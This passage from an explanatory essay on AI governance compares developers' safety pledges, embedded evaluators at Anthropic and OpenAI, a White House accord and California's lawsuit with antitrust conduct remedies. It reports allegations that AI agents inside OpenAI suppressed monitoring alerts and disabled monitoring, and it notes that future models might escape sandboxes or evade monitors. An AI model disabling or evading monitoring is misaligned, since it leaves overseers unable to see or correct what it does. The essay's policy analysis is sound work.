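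The amount of material is a problem even when it is readable. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents because there was too much for people to read. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

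### Promises by developers

Filtering an AI model's training data limits the model itself, but a company's promise to filter the data is a behavioral commitment, so someone has to check that the company keeps it.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. Anthropic had written the pledge itself and could change it without anyone's permission, whereas Live Nation needed a court's approval to change its decree.

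Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, it had to negotiate its 2025 reorganization with state attorneys general, who oversee charities and could take it to court. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said that an investigation lasting a year and a half had secured concessions that would ensure OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritized safety and stayed in California. It is much harder to check whether a company prioritizes safety than where it has its headquarters.

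In November 2026, the same attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

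The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, companies could face legal consequences for breaking even voluntary promises. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would be a conduct remedy. The judge would then need a way to tell whether OpenAI was testing its models safely, and that could be hard. According to the Associated Press, the suit cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

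### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research performs this kind of evaluation and so stands to gain from its argument, but the argument fits what happened in July.

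In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

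Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need details that a company regards as trade secrets.

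Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role at the company to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank supervisors have more power. A bank cannot choose its supervisor or ask it to leave, and the supervisor can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and its main power is to publish.

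On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot and includes protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, technical feasibility or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo's staff may interview. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but other observers have made similar criticisms.

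In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

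### The White House accord

Six companies signed the one-page, voluntary AI Responsibility Accord on September 29, 2026. It has four layers of controls and audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A company must monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team must make sure the controls work. An external reviewer and the company's board provide the other two layers. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing."

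CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. An auditor who starts on time could therefore spend the first month without agreed minimum standards to apply.

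| Commitment | Who checks it | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Mainly Anthropic | Rewrite the pledge |
| OpenAI's 2025 concessions to California | The state's attorney general | Investigate and sue |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Publish findings, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four outside organizations, with the access OpenAI agrees to | Report findings on agreed terms |
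| White House accord | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Report problems within the company |

Only the attorney general can ask a court to punish the company. For the other commitments, the expected penalty is mostly a loss of reputation. That may still matter to a company that sells its products as safe, but nobody has set the size of the penalty in advance. The Live Nation decree, by contrast, set it at $1 million per violation.

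### How far the parallel with remedies goes

After a divestiture, the buyer loses money if the old arrangement returns, and it can defend its legal rights in court. But nobody owns the knowledge that a developer filters out of a model, and nobody loses revenue when a user puts it back. The people the model might then harm are strangers who may learn of the change only afterward.

Hugging Face came closer to being a defender because it had rights over its own systems and detected the attack. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. A victim that can detect an attack and sue gives a developer a reason to maintain its safeguards. But victims can detect an attack only once it has begun, and many would be less skilled at this than Hugging Face.

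An AI developer may not know what its own system is doing, as OpenAI's ignorance shows. This differs from the usual worry under a conduct order, which is that the company knows why a shipment was late and the agency does not. The developer can report in good faith that a limit is holding when it has already failed, as Microsoft may have done with its missing browser screen. Independent evaluators are therefore useful even in a company that has nothing to hide.

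Mergers that undo a breakup, like those of the old Bell companies, are easier to see than the return of a capability removed from an AI model. Someone who downloads a filtered model can retrain it in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For a model on the developer's own servers, restoring network access may take only one settings change. An evaluator with employee-like access might notice that change, but an outsider who tests only the public product might not.

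More capable AI can make a limit obsolete, as market changes did to some conduct orders, but the consequences may be worse. When Microsoft's browser commitment became less relevant, the danger it addressed had also shrunk. If a more capable model can escape a sandbox or evade a monitor that worked on its predecessor, the limit becomes weaker while the possible harm increases.

Filtering could become obsolete in the same way if a larger model can work out the missing facts from the harmless text that remains. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model and leaves the effect of scale to future work. Until someone measures that effect, a developer that relies on filtering will have to test each new model to see whether the knowledge is still missing.
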